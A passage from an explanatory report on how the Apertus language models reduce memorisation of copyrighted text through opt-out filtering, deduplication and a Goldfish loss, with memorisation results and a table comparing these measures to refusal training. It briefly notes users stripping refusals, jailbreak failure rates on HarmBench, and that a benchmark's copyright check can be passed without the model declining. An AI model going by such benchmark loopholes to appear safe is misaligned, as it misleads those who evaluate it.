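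The Apertus developers first filtered their web data for consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. In January 2025, the developers collected these files from the websites that contribute the most text. They then removed all data from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones. They also used only code with permissive licences.

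Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, kept these rules for a newer version and excluded data licensed only for research or noncommercial use. They also show that the amount of data left depends heavily on whether sites with no recorded preference are assumed to permit use. In one collection of web pages with images, removing sites known to have opted out discarded about 2% of the data, while keeping only sites listed in their robots.txt database would have discarded about 96%.

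A website's opt-out doesn't cover copies of the same work on other sites. If a publisher blocks crawlers but a fan posts the same lyrics on a site that allows crawling, the lyrics can stay in the training data. Respecting opt-outs is a reasonable answer to owners' objections, but it doesn't reliably keep a particular song out of a model.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text and works best on exact copies. Copies of lyrics and famous speeches are harder to match because they appear online with different line breaks, introductions and spelling.

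Apertus also changes the training objective. Its Goldfish loss leaves out some tokens when it calculates how well the model predicts a text:

L = −(1/n)[G₁ ln P(x₁) + G₂ ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + G_N ln P(x_N | x₁ … x_{N−1})]

Each G is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tokens that count. Apertus leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss, or roughly ten in a 500-token passage. The model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. If it later starts reproducing the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess can lead it away from the original.

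A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to leave out. Every exact copy of a passage therefore has the same gaps, and the model cannot fill them by seeing the passage again.

To measure memorisation, the developers put passages from public-domain books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They later gave the base models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The table shows the average overlap for the 70-billion-parameter model, where 1 would mean the whole original appeared in order.

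| Copies in the training data | Most probable token each time | Tokens chosen with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 |

Even after the model had seen 128 copies of a passage, the overlap was almost the same as for passages it had never seen. The longest exact match grew only from about five tokens to six or seven. The column for sampling with some randomness matters because the model often repeated itself when it always chose the most probable token, and that repetition could have hidden memorised text. The result is impressive, but without a model of the same size trained on the same passages with an ordinary loss, we can't tell how much of the low overlap is due to the Goldfish loss.

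The model still reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages with an overlap of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. These works appeared many times in the training data in slightly different forms. A single extra line break changes the hash, and with it which tokens are left out, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens missing from another. A hit song copied across dozens of lyrics sites could be memorized in the same way. This is a concern for copyright because the method may be weakest for the texts that users are most likely to request.

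### What each measure prevents

| Measure | What it prevents | Whom it restrains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Agreeing to recite a text or misuse a passage | People who use the model as released | Refused legitimate requests |
| Filtering biology documents | Learning much of the hazardous knowledge | Also people who alter the model, until they retrain it enough | Lost legitimate biology |
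| Respecting opt-outs and licences | Learning from excluded sources | All users, unless the text also appears elsewhere | Less training data |
| Deduplication and the Goldfish loss | Memorising text word for word | All users, but less reliably for famous works | Data processing and about 2% of the training signal |

Anyone can add refusal training to a finished model in days, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. The other measures require control of pretraining. The Allen Institute could use them for a future Olmo, but a developer who starts from Llama inherits whatever it has memorised.

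Refusal training is hard to replace for contextual requests because the user supplies the information that filtering the pretraining data would remove. The pretraining measures in Apertus did not make its chat models refuse reliably. The 8-billion-parameter model still failed on 16.2% of plain HarmBench requests, and the 70-billion-parameter model failed on 10.3%. The developers leave resistance to jailbreaks to whoever deploys the models.

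Copyright offers more room for prevention because developers can reduce how much text a model memorises. Reducing memorisation still protects against copying when users remove the model's refusals. On the Munich court's reasoning, it would also address the copy inside the model, which a refusal does not. But HarmBench's copyright check counts invented lyrics as a pass, so a developer who uses the Goldfish loss to reduce memorisation could get a nearly perfect score with a model that has never learned to decline.
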